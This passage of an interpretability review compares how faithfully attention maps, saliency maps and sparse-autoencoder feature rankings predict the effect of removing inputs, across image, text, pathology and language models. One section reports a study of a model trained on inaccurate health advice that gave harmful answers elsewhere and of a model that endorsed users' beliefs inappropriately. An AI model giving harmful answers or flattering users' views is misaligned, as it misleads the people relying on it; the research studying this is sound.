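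The hand results are stronger, although the random control has the same scattered shape. Ahmed and Syfullah also found that the sharper maps were less faithful. Grad-CAM++ highlighted the fingers tightly, while Grad-CAM covered the whole hand and some of the area around it. When they multiplied each image by its map, confidence fell by 97.40% on average with Grad-CAM++ and by 53.71% with Grad-CAM. The network apparently uses more of the hand than the sharper maps show. However, a tighter map also darkens more of the picture, which could explain some of the difference.

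### Maps trained to do well on the curves

Researchers who judge maps by insertion area can train a network to produce maps that score well on it. In Ra-NEM, by Møller and colleagues, a second network takes the internal activations of the network being explained and outputs a score for every pixel. During training, they choose a random number k, keep the k highest-scoring pixels, and replace the others with blur, zeros or noise. They then run the original network on the result and adjust the second network so that confidence in the original prediction drops less.

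The second network was trained on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested on 1,000 others. Averaged over four image classifiers, Ra-NEM scored 0.494 for insertion area minus deletion area, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. It came first on three of the classifiers and fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.139 lower than RISE. Its reported running time was 0.004 seconds, compared with 12.835 seconds for RISE.

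A high score is weaker evidence of faithfulness when the score was also the training target. The second network can learn how the classifier reacts to pictures with most pixels missing, and choose pixels that work well in them. For example, a few bright pixels arranged like the outline of a dog against black might raise the "dog" score, even if they had little influence in the complete photograph. Group-CAM and LAYER have a milder form of this problem because their scores also come from masking the input.

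Møller and colleagues reply that Ra-NEM trains with three replacement values and random values of k, and that their evaluation uses both curves with different replacements. This protects against a map that works for only one setting. But the replacements they compared in the evaluation were noise, zeros and blur, all of which they had also used in training. Even among these, Ra-NEM's lead over RISE on ConvNeXt varied threefold, from 0.063 with blur to 0.163 with noise and 0.199 with zeros.

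Most researchers remove the highest-ranked pixels first, but Møller and colleagues define the deletion curve by removing the lowest-ranked pixels first and plotting how much the output has changed. With a single replacement value, the insertion and deletion areas then always add up to one. Under this definition, both curves measure whether a map's top-ranked pixels are sufficient, not whether they are necessary.

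In a more informative test, Møller and colleagues measured how much of an image they had to replace with zeros before the predicted class changed. On ResNet-50, the share was 16.8% for Ra-NEM and 24.2% for RISE, and on ConvNeXt it was 21.2% and 43.8%. Ra-NEM was not trained on this measure, so the result suggests that its top pixels are also more necessary to the prediction. However, zero was again a replacement value used in its training. A stricter test would use a kind of replacement kept out of training and compare the top-ranked regions with random regions of the same size and shape.

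## Removing what the model attends to

Researchers who cover part of an image have to put something in its place. With attention, they can avoid this by setting a position's attention weight to zero and scaling up the other weights until they sum to one, so that the model averages over the remaining positions. This makes attention rankings fairly easy to test, both in text classifiers and in models that make diagnoses from tissue slides.

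### Why a large weight can have a small effect

The formula for deleting a patch from a slide implies that removing a heavily weighted position changes little if its content resembles the weighted average. This happens when the same evidence appears in several places. Suppose a news item has four sentences with attention weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first three are about football and each provides evidence of 3 for "sport", while the last is neutral and provides 0. A linear classifier gives the item a score of 2.7. Removing the most attended sentence lowers the score only to 2.5, because most of its weight goes to the other football sentences. Removing the least attended sentence raises the score to 3.0, the largest change from removing any one sentence.

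Zeroing the top weight without rescaling the others would have lowered the score by 1.2 instead of 0.2. Rescaling therefore matters as much here as the replacement value does for images.

### Zeroing weights in text classifiers

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested attention rankings in networks that sort Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics or predict the ratings in IMDB, Amazon or Yelp reviews. Some of the networks attend to all the words in a document at once. Others, called hierarchical attention networks, attend to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences.

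They zeroed weights in the last attention layer, rescaled the rest, and ran the classification layer again. Without the rescaling, the weighted average would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training. Since everything before the attention layer stays the same, the test shows only whether the weights rank the layer's own inputs correctly. Those inputs may already mix information from many words, so an attention ranking could pass this test and still be wrong about the words themselves.

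They first removed one weight at a time, comparing the effect of removing the largest weight with that of removing a random one. Removing the largest nearly always changed the output probabilities more. In the exceptions, the difference in effect was small and the two weights tended to be close in size. But even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, removing either one often had almost the same effect.

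Few of these changes were large enough to flip the decision. The hierarchical networks with recurrent encoders read the text in sequence in both directions. For these networks, removing the top weight flipped the decision and removing a random weight did not in 7.6% to 12.2% of test documents, depending on the dataset. Neither removal flipped it in 84.2% to 89.6%. This surprised Serrano and Smith, because these networks typically attend to ten sentences or fewer. They suggest, as a partial explanation, that several sentences may each be enough to identify the topic.

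They then removed items in ranked order until the decision flipped, and recorded what share of the items they had removed. A ranking that puts the decisive items first should flip the decision early. The ideal comparison would be with the smallest set of items whose removal flips it, but a document with n items has 2ⁿ subsets. They therefore compared attention with three other rankings:

- a random order;
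- the gradient of the top class's probability with respect to each attention weight, from highest to lowest;
- that gradient multiplied by the attention weight.

The third ranking is attribution applied to attention weights.

Removing items in order of attention weight often flipped the decision sooner than removing them in random order, but both gradient-based rankings usually did better. In ten of the 16 networks with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention in over half of the test documents. In all 16, the documents where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight often improved the ranking slightly.

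Because the classification layer is linear apart from its softmax, the gradient ranking orders positions entirely by their content and ignores how much attention each one received. It still came close to the combined ranking, which suggests that in Serrano and Smith's experiments, a position's content predicted its effect better than its attention weight did.

However, the test gives gradients an advantage. Removing enough of the evidence for a decision flips it, and the gradient ranking starts with the strongest evidence for the current decision. An attention ranking may also put evidence against the decision near the top, and removing that evidence makes the decision firmer. Attention could therefore rank positions reasonably well by the size of their effect and still need more removals to flip the decision. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that a looser definition of importance would count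 influence towards any class.

The number of removals needed to flip a decision depended heavily on the encoder. In networks without one, decisions flipped after far fewer removals, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. Decisions flipped later in networks with convolutional encoders, where each word's representation draws on only two neighbours on either side, and later still in networks with recurrent encoders. For some combinations of network and ranking, at least half of the documents kept their original decision until nearly everything had been removed, even though the networks that attend to words usually have hundreds of them to remove. Apparently, a recurrent encoder can copy the evidence from a few words into the representations of many others, so that removing a small set of positions doesn't flip the decision, whichever ranking is used to choose them.

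### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance, and whether different weights would have produced a different prediction.

For the first test, they deleted each word in turn, recorded the change in output, and compared the resulting ranking with the attention ranking. They also compared the attention ranking with one based on gradients. Their measure of agreement, Kendall's τ, is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on only half of the pairs. The table shows average values of τ for several tasks. Where it gives a range, the range covers the task's two classes.

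| Task | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Gradient, simple encoder | Word deletion, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital records | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

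A τ of 0.30 means that, apart from ties, attention and word deletion rank about 65% of pairs in the same order. Agreement was much higher with the simple encoder, which processes each word separately. This fits the finding that attention did better in networks without encoders.

Word deletion is an imperfect standard. If a review says "terrible" five times, deleting one of them may barely change the prediction, and a ranking of such tiny effects is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace accept that irrelevant words could lower the correlations, and that attention might still agree with the other measures about the top few words. But they argue that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and word deletion, and on average those two agreed much better than either did with attention.

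In the second test, they kept the network's internal representations fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output, even when one word had received most of the attention. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 in classification tasks. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was". With both sets of weights, the network scored the review 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

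Records of patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the attention weights changed the predictions for these records a lot, and it was hard to find different weights that gave the same prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these records are strong signs of diabetes, so the predicted probability drops when the network stops attending to them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation tests convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A network's attention component is trained together with its other layers, so a search that picks weights separately for each document may find ones that no trained network would produce. Very different weights can also easily give the same result, because an average IMDB review has 179 tokens and the output is a single number. They added that a second explanation doesn't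 make the first one false.

They first tested whether the networks needed attention by training versions that gave every position the same weight. Performance hardly changed on two tasks. With equal weights, the F1 score was 0.960 on news topics and 0.934 on hockey and baseball posts, compared with 0.964 and 0.942 with learned weights. (F1 combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.) They dropped both tasks because changing attention weights that a network doesn't need proves little. Jain and Wallace had found some of their lowest correlations on the hockey and baseball posts.

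Next, they trained eight networks with different random starting values to see how much these alone change the attention weights. On film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the weights were fairly stable. On records of patients without diabetes, the weights differed widely between networks, so finding alternative weights for those records is less impressive.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. On all four remaining tasks, F1 scores stayed level with those of the original networks, while attention differed by at least 0.4 out of a maximum of about 0.69. The alternative weights were less extreme than those from the separate searches, but Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the result should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the only faithful explanation.

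Their main evidence for attention comes from a simpler network that processes each word separately. They gave it fixed attention weights from different sources and measured its F1 score.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
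| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network more than weights it learned itself, and the alternative weights were much worse on three of the four tasks. Attention weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for a task, but this result does not establish how much the original network's prediction depends on those words. A word may be very useful to a network that processes each word separately but unnecessary to the recurrent network because it has copied the same evidence to other positions.

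The dispute does not undermine the correlations between attention and the effect of deleting a word. For recurrent encoders, these correlations range from 0.30 to 0.44 on the four tasks that Wiegreffe and Pinter kept. Attention in these networks predicts the effect of deleting a word better than chance, but it ranks many pairs of words in the wrong order.

### Attention heat maps of tissue slides

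Pathology researchers still commonly use attention maps to explain slide models. The maps can seem convincing because they often highlight the right tissue. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) examines a model that uses the attention pooling described earlier to detect breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes. On ten slides with tumours, the model's attention weights separated tumour patches from other patches better than the paper's own explanation method did. That method did far better than removing one patch at a time and ranking the patches by the effect.

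A model can easily do without one of hundreds of tumour patches, so the poor result for single removals does not mean that the rankings are wrong about what the model depends on. Checking whether the highest-ranked patches lie in the tumour tests only plausibility. To test faithfulness, researchers have to remove enough patches to change the prediction.

Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024), in *xMIL*, did this for four tasks: detecting metastases, distinguishing two types of lung cancer, recognising human papillomavirus (HPV) infection in head and neck tumours, and detecting mutations in the TP53 gene in lung tumours. The slides had about 10,000 patches on average. For slides that the model classified correctly, they removed patches in ranked order and recorded the probability of the predicted class. The table shows the area under the resulting curve, where lower is better.

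| Model and task | Random | Attention | Single patch | Integrated gradients | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling, metastases | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Attention pooling, lung cancer type | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Attention pooling, HPV | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Attention pooling, TP53 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Transformer, metastases | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
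| Transformer, lung cancer type | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Transformer, HPV | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Transformer, TP53 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.24 |

The single-patch method gives the model one patch at a time and uses the model's prediction as that patch's score. Relevance propagation is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that Hense and colleagues adapted to slide models. Attention rollout provides the attention scores for the transformer, which lets patches exchange information before the final prediction.

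Attention had a lower area than the random order in every row, but relevance propagation always did better than attention. Hense and colleagues conclude that attention is unfaithful outside the simple task of finding metastases. That seems too harsh for TP53, where attention had an area of 0.64 on the transformer, against 0.94 for the random order, and did better than the single-patch method. For HPV, attention was barely better than random.

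As in the text experiments, the test favours rankings that separate evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. Relevance propagation does this, but attention weights cannot because they are never negative. If a slide contains signs both for and against an HPV infection, removing tissue in order of attention may remove both together and leave the balance unchanged. This is a fault if readers take the map to show the reasons for a diagnosis, but less of one if the map is meant only to show where influential tissue lies.

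The single-patch method has a different weakness because it ignores how patches interact. For one head and neck slide, the model gave the whole slide an HPV score close to 0 but scored every patch between 0.95 and 0.97 on its own.

In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to ten datasets and three kinds of model, and added tasks such as predicting survival. They removed patches from the top of each ranking and, in a separate run, from the bottom, then measured the area between the two curves. A random ranking should score about zero, because its top and bottom are interchangeable. They found attention maps unfaithful in almost all cases. The single-patch method, relevance propagation and integrated gradients did best overall, although the best choice depended mainly on the task and the kind of model.

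Integrated gradients had done no better than random on three of the four transformer tasks in the 2024 study, so a method's success on one set of models is weak evidence that it will work on another. Attention did poorly in both studies, which share several authors and much of their method. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* modifies the patches in a slide and also finds that attention maps often highlight regions that do not directly influence the prediction, in models that detect breast cancer metastases.

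### Training models to rely on the highlighted patches

If attention is an unreliable guide to the evidence, researchers can train a model to use evidence that is easier to identify. In Li and Su's GCE-MIL, a selector gives each patch a gate πᵢ between 0 and 1 that sets how much the patch contributes to the prediction. Training penalises the selector when the average gate exceeds 0.05, so the model learns to work with about 5% of the patches.

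The selector also learns to cover eight short descriptions of tissue, such as "gland formation" and "mitotic activity". If rᵢₘ measures how well patch i matches description m, the coverage of that description is

vₘ = 1 − Πᵢ(1 − πᵢrᵢₘ).

Two patches with gates of 1 and matches of 0.8 give a coverage of 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. A third identical patch raises it only to 0.992, so repeated evidence adds little coverage. To produce the final set, GCE-MIL keeps the patches with gates above 0.5 and adds more until every description has a coverage of at least 0.95.

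Li and Su compared these sets with sets of about 5% of patches chosen in other ways from BRACS, the collection of breast tissue slides. Occlusion ranks patches by the effect of hiding them.

| Patches chosen by | Macro-F1 with only these patches | Loss when these patches are removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.431 | 0.048 |
| Attention | 0.597 | 0.151 |
| Gradient | 0.613 | 0.166 |
| Occlusion | 0.628 | 0.196 |
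| GCE-MIL | 0.748 | 0.412 |

GCE-MIL also did much better than attention across all nine datasets and nine model designs. Removing the patches it selected lowered the score by 0.176 on average, over five times as much as removing the most attended patches. Keeping only the patches it selected raised the score by 0.004.

However, Li and Su train the selector and the model together. A model that learns to make its predictions from 5% of the patches will do well with those patches and badly without them. The results show that such a model can be accurate using few patches, but they don't show which patches an ordinary attention model was using. One way to find out would be to measure how well the ordinary model does with and without the selected patches.

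The other rows in the table are more favorable to attention than the headline comparison. Attention achieves about 84% of occlusion's advantage over random choice when only the chosen patches are kept, and about 70% when they are removed. In a separate test on BRACS, removing the first set of eight highly attended patches lowered the prediction by 0.113, while removing eight random patches had almost no effect. Attention is clearly informative about these slides, even though the model often doesn't need the patches that attention ranks highest.

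*CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) changes how the model learns its attention weights by adding a second set, called counterfactual attention, which uses the same patch representations and classifier as the main set. Training keeps the two sets of weights similar but pushes the resulting predictions apart. The main weights should then favour patches that support the correct class, and the counterfactual weights those that count against it.

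They first tested this on synthetic slides made of handwritten digits instead of tissue, so they knew the role of every digit. In the Four Bags task, the class depends on whether the set contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. In the Adjacent Pairs task, the model has to detect consecutive digits between 0 and 4, so a 2 counts as evidence only if a 1 or a 3 is also present. The table shows how well each score identifies supporting digits, and its average performance across supporting and opposing digits, where 100 is perfect.

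| Score | Adjacent Pairs, supporting | Adjacent Pairs, both kinds | Four Bags, supporting | Four Bags, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 76.9 | 61.5 | 86.8 | 53.1 |
| Single digits, ordinary model | 78.5 | 78.5 | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| CAR-MIL attention | 85.7 | 84.6 | 86.8 | 89.7 |

On Four Bags, ordinary attention and CAR-MIL found supporting digits equally well, so the whole difference between them comes from opposing digits. For ordinary attention, Chraki and colleagues treated the lowest weights as evidence against the class, but a low weight may only mean that a digit is irrelevant. CAR-MIL has separate weights for opposing evidence. On Adjacent Pairs, CAR-MIL also identified supporting digits better than ordinary attention did, which is stronger evidence that the training improved the main attention weights.

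On real slides with metastases, the result depended on the measure used to compare the two sets of weights. One version of CAR-MIL located tumour patches slightly better than ordinary attention (94.8 against 93.2), and the other slightly worse (91.7). High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model's attention map will show where the tumour is. A transformer in the same comparison scored 99.9 for classifying slides, but its attention scored only 28.2 for locating tumour patches.

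Chraki and colleagues also removed patches from real slides in ranked order. Confidence fell steadily for CAR-MIL but not for ordinary attention. They interpret this as evidence that CAR-MIL's attention is more faithful. But they ranked CAR-MIL's patches by the difference between its two sets of weights, and the ordinary model's patches by attention alone. The two curves also come from different models. Ranking one CAR-MIL model's patches by its main attention weights, and then by the difference, would show whether its attention had become more faithful or whether the improvement came from subtracting the opposing evidence.

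## Switching off internal features one at a time

Setting an attention weight to zero removes everything the model would have drawn from a position. To test a ranking of SAE features, researchers need to remove a single feature and leave the other activations at that position unchanged.

### How a single-feature ablation works

An SAE rarely rebuilds a layer's activations perfectly. If x is the original list of activations at a token, then

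x = constant + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ + e,

where e is the part that the SAE fails to capture. To ablate feature i, researchers usually take these steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record x at one or more tokens.
2. Use the SAE's encoder to read the feature's activation aᵢ at each of these tokens.
3. Pick a replacement value r and change x to x + (r − aᵢ)dᵢ.
4. Pass the changed activations through the remaining layers.
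5. Record the change in the logit margin, or in another output chosen in advance.

With r = 0, step 3 subtracts aᵢdᵢ. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses this subtraction and repeats it with the same number of random features as a control.

Step 3 also leaves the error e in place. Suppose x has a value of 12 in some direction: 7 from the feature, 3 from the other features and 2 from the error. Subtracting the feature leaves 5. If a researcher instead passed on the SAE's rebuilt activations without the feature, only 3 would be left, because this would remove the error's 2 as well as the feature's 7.

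Guo and colleagues keep the reconstruction error in their ablations. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, run the model on the reconstructed activations twice, with and without the feature. Both runs omit the error, so it doesn't inflate the difference between them. But the later layers receive only an approximation of their normal input, so they may respond to the feature differently.

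Studies also differ in where they remove the feature. Templeton and colleagues ablate a feature one token at a time, while Guo and colleagues ablate it at every token except the first. If a ranking sums each feature's activations over the whole prompt, the matching test removes the feature at every token, because a test at one token would miss most of the contribution of a feature that is weakly active on many tokens.

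### Zero ablation and mean ablation

Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on every input, and the output depends on it with a weight of 1. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which lowers the output by 10. Mean ablation sets it to its average, which is already 10, so the output doesn't change. Zero ablation measures how much the output depends on the feature being active at all, while mean ablation measures how much it depends on the feature's activation differing from its average.

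An activation ranking would put this feature near the top for every prompt. That ranking is correct under zero ablation, but it poorly explains why the model answered this prompt differently from another.

Zero ablation and mean ablation also treat inactive features differently. If a feature is off but has an average activation of 2, zero ablation does nothing, while mean ablation sets it to 2 and may change the output. A model might classify a review as positive partly because a feature for negation is inactive. Mean ablation can detect this, but an activation ranking always puts an inactive feature last.

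The average depends on which texts are included. Guo and colleagues average a feature's activation within one task, while Dupre la Tour and Mossing average over a large and varied set of prompts. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on every question about national languages and an average of 0.1 in general text. Replacing its activation on these questions with the task average has no effect, while replacing it with the general average removes almost all of the activation.

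Dupre la Tour and Mossing also define a feature's activation more loosely, skipping the SAE's encoder and measuring how far the model's whole activation vector extends along the feature's direction. If another feature has an activation of 8 and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the first feature's direction, it adds 4 to the measurement. Ablating the measured amount then removes part of the other feature too.

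### The Kobe Bryant prompt

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues compared activation with zero ablation on Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". To answer "Sacramento", the model has to connect Bryant with Los Angeles, Los Angeles with California, and California with its capital. They measured the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Albany", the model's most likely alternative among capitals with one-token names.

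"Scaling Monosemanticity" used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with about a million features to study how a model completes "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". It ablated each active feature in turn. The five features with the largest effects responded to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team. Most people would mention the same things if asked to explain the answer, Sacramento. But when the features were ranked by activation, the Lakers feature came 70th, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd.

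Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects. When features were ranked by attribution instead, which multiplies the activation by a gradient, the overlap was eight. Three is still better than chance, because at least 162 features were active on the prompt, and ten picked at random would on average include fewer than one of the ten with the largest effects.

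Templeton and colleagues then changed the question to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. Ablating the Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects on the answer, "Boston", but ablating the California and Los Angeles features now had little effect. This suggests that the features with large effects were ones the model needed for the particular question, not just features related to basketball in Los Angeles.

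They ran the same comparison on a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone and the model has to complete "John feels". The features with the largest effects on the choice between "sad" and "happy" responded to a wish for solitude and to sadness. Excluding several highly active features that responded to the start-of-text token, the solitude feature was also the most active, but the next two responded to the "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone". Over both prompts, the correlation with ablation effects was 0.12 for activation and about 0.81 for attribution.

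Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt "a somewhat cherry-picked example". When they used other baseline answers, ablation sometimes picked out features for trivia questions or places in general. On some other prompts, it mostly picked out features tied to the words of the prompt or to the answer itself. They suspect that the relevant computation for those prompts happens before or after the middle layer they studied. The results show that activation can be a poor guide to importance, but two prompts are too few to estimate how often.

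### Shortlisting features for an unwanted behaviour

Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI made a larger comparison in December 2025. They studied a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and, as a side effect, gave harmful answers on other subjects. They made two lists of 100 SAE features that might be responsible.

For the activation list, they took the features whose activations differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one. For the attribution list, they collected 35 pairs of answers from the misbehaving model, each with one harmful and one acceptable answer to the same prompt. They then took the features whose attribution was highest for the harmful answers relative to the acceptable ones.

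The researchers tested each feature by suppressing it in the misbehaving model or amplifying it in a well-behaved one, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. More features from the attribution list than from the activation list changed the amount of misbehaviour, and the average change was larger for the attribution list. They got the same result with 148 pairs of answers for a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have.

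One feature ranked first on both attribution lists. Amplifying it increased harmful answers by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature on either list. The texts that activate it most are political arguments, but amplifying it makes the model's answers aggressive and incendiary. A researcher who labelled the feature from those texts might not have expected this effect.

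However, the activation list compares two models, while the attribution list compares two completions from one model. Further training can change how active a feature is without making that feature a cause of the harmful answers. The better results for attribution may therefore come partly from comparing completions of the same prompt.

Building both lists from the pairs of answers would not separate these explanations. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the attribution over the prompt tokens, where the activations are identical for both answers, so only the gradients differ. A cleaner test would rank the features on those prompts once by activation alone and once by attribution, then ablate the top features from each ranking.

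Arad and colleagues found a similar gap when choosing features for steering, which means amplifying a feature to push the model's text towards a concept. Researchers often choose these features by the inputs that activate them most, but Arad and colleagues used the output score described earlier, which measures how much amplifying a feature promotes the tokens associated with it. When they dropped features with low output scores, the average number of these tokens in a short generated text rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Dropping random features made no significant difference.

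Part of this improvement comes from the method itself, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens. AxBench, a separate benchmark for steering, provides a more independent test. On the larger of the two models, filtering raised the AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at a later one. The inputs that activate a feature most strongly therefore appear to be a weak basis for predicting what amplifying it will do.

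### Predicting the effect of a single ablation

Guo and colleagues ranked features by how strongly each feature's activations were associated with the log-probability of the right answer across many prompts, rather than by activation level. They proved that recorded activations generally do not determine the effect of an intervention, and their experiments measured how much the associations and the intervention effects can differ.

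In one example, the language model Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The association test selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the first-ranked feature raised the probability to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403. The 23rd feature had therefore been making the correct answer less likely.

Zero ablation subtracts a feature's activation at each token, so the size of the total change shows how active the feature was across the prompt. In this example, that size was 97 for the first-ranked feature and 24 for the 23rd, so the first-ranked feature was four times as active but had much less effect. On similar prompts about Lebanon and Italy, the more active of the two again had the smaller effect.

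Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results. They required a task in which features chosen by attribution had a larger combined effect than those chosen by association, and only this one qualified. The example shows that such a reversal can happen, but not how common it is.

Their main test covers four language models and thousands of single-feature ablations. For each prompt and feature, they predicted the change in the answer's log-probability twice, once from the gradient on that prompt and once from a linear probe fitted to recorded activations. The table shows how often each method predicted the right sign for non-zero effects, and the correlation between predicted and actual changes within tasks.

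| Model | Ablations | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Correlation, gradient | Correlation, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1,795 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10,727 | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29,180 | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,782 | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe reads only the last token, so it often predicts no change, which Guo and colleagues count as wrong. The low figures therefore don't mean that the probe usually predicts the opposite direction.

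When Guo and colleagues fitted probes to averages over all of the prompt's tokens, hardly any probe missed an ablation completely. But the probes' predictions still disagreed in sign with the attribution for 16% to 54% of features, and the attribution was typically only 6% to 30% as large as the prediction.

The gradient was less reliable for the size of an effect than for its sign, at least in the two Gemma models. It also became less useful as the intervention grew. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether each ranking's top feature was the one with the largest response per unit of steering. With steps of one standard deviation, attribution was right in all 28 cases and the association test in 4, about as many as random choice. When the step equalled the feature's maximum activation, attribution was right in 16 cases. At five times the maximum, it was right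 in 5.

Removing a strongly active feature is a large change, so gradient estimates have to extrapolate furthest for the features at the top of an activation ranking. Researchers therefore have the most reason to check those estimates with actual ablations.

### Which features are on, and which of those matter

Xie and Al-Moubayed tested several attribution methods on GPT-2 Small, using 32,768 SAE features from one layer and sentences from film reviews. They trained two probes to predict from these features whether a review was positive. One was linear and the other was a small neural network. They then scored each feature by its contribution to the probe's prediction, using three methods:

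- SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over the different orders in which features could be added.
- Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual activations.
- Gradient times input, which is the attribution formula for mean ablation, applied to the probe.

For the neural-network probe, the rank correlations between these methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed then raised each of 116 features in GPT-2 and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". The correlations between a score's size and the size of this change were only 0.20 to 0.28, and the correlations for direction were slightly negative, from −0.16 to −0.03. Methods can therefore agree with one another and still poorly predict the effect of an intervention.

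The attribution scores explain the probe, but the ablation test measures GPT-2, so these results are weaker evidence against attribution than they seem. A probe can use information that doesn't affect the language model's next-word prediction. Templeton and colleagues and Guo and colleagues took gradients of the language model's own output, which is probably much of the reason their scores agreed better with ablation.

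The averaged scores are also statistically noisy. For the linear probe, all three methods reduce to the feature's weight times the difference between two averages, one over 2,000 test sentences and the other over 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so this difference is mostly sampling noise, and its sign is weak evidence about the feature. The probe's raw weights, which avoid this problem, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effect, compared with −0.05 for the averaged scores. The same noise probably affects all three methods on the neural-network probe, which could help explain why they agree.

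A second experiment is more informative about activation. For each of 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed compared local SHAP scores, computed for that sentence, with global scores averaged over many sentences. They ablated each of the top 20 features by either score and compared the size of its effect with the size of both its scores. The table gives the average rank correlations.

| Probe and candidates | Local score | Global score |
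|---|---|---|
| Linear, all candidates | 0.41 | −0.27 |
| Linear, active candidates only | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Neural network, all candidates | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| Neural network, active candidates only | 0.08 | 0.37 |

Local scores far outperformed global scores when Xie and Al-Moubayed included inactive features. Among active features only, that advantage disappeared for the linear probe and reversed for the neural network. A feature with a high global score is often off in a particular sentence, and zero-ablating it then has no effect. Local scores reflect which features are on, which is enough to give them an advantage when inactive features are included.

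Activation may work in much the same way. Zero ablation can change the output only if the feature is active, so activation separates the features that could have influenced the output from those that could not, but it does not necessarily rank the active ones correctly. This is an inference from how the local scores behaved, because Xie and Al-Moubayed did not rank features by activation alone. The local scores also contained some information beyond activation strength, since they still had correlations of 0.18 and 0.15 with effect size after the researchers controlled for it across all candidates.

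Setting features to zero may have lowered all of these figures, because SHAP instead compares a feature with its average over the background sentences. If a feature has an activation of 3, an average of 5 and a weight of 1, its SHAP score is −2 because it is less active than usual, but setting it to zero lowers the output by 3. Mean ablation, which replaces a feature with its average, would have matched SHAP more closely. The experiment also covers only one small model, one layer and one task.

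Activation-matched controls can also separate how strongly a feature activates from what it does. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) pairs each feature that responds to a single token with a random feature from the same SAE whose average activation is within a factor of two. In all eight combinations of model and SAE, ablating the single-token feature lowered its token's logit more than ablating the control did. So features with similar activations can differ consistently in their effect on a given output. But this test is fairly easy to pass, because there is no particular reason to expect a random feature to affect that token.

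### Where in the text the feature is removed

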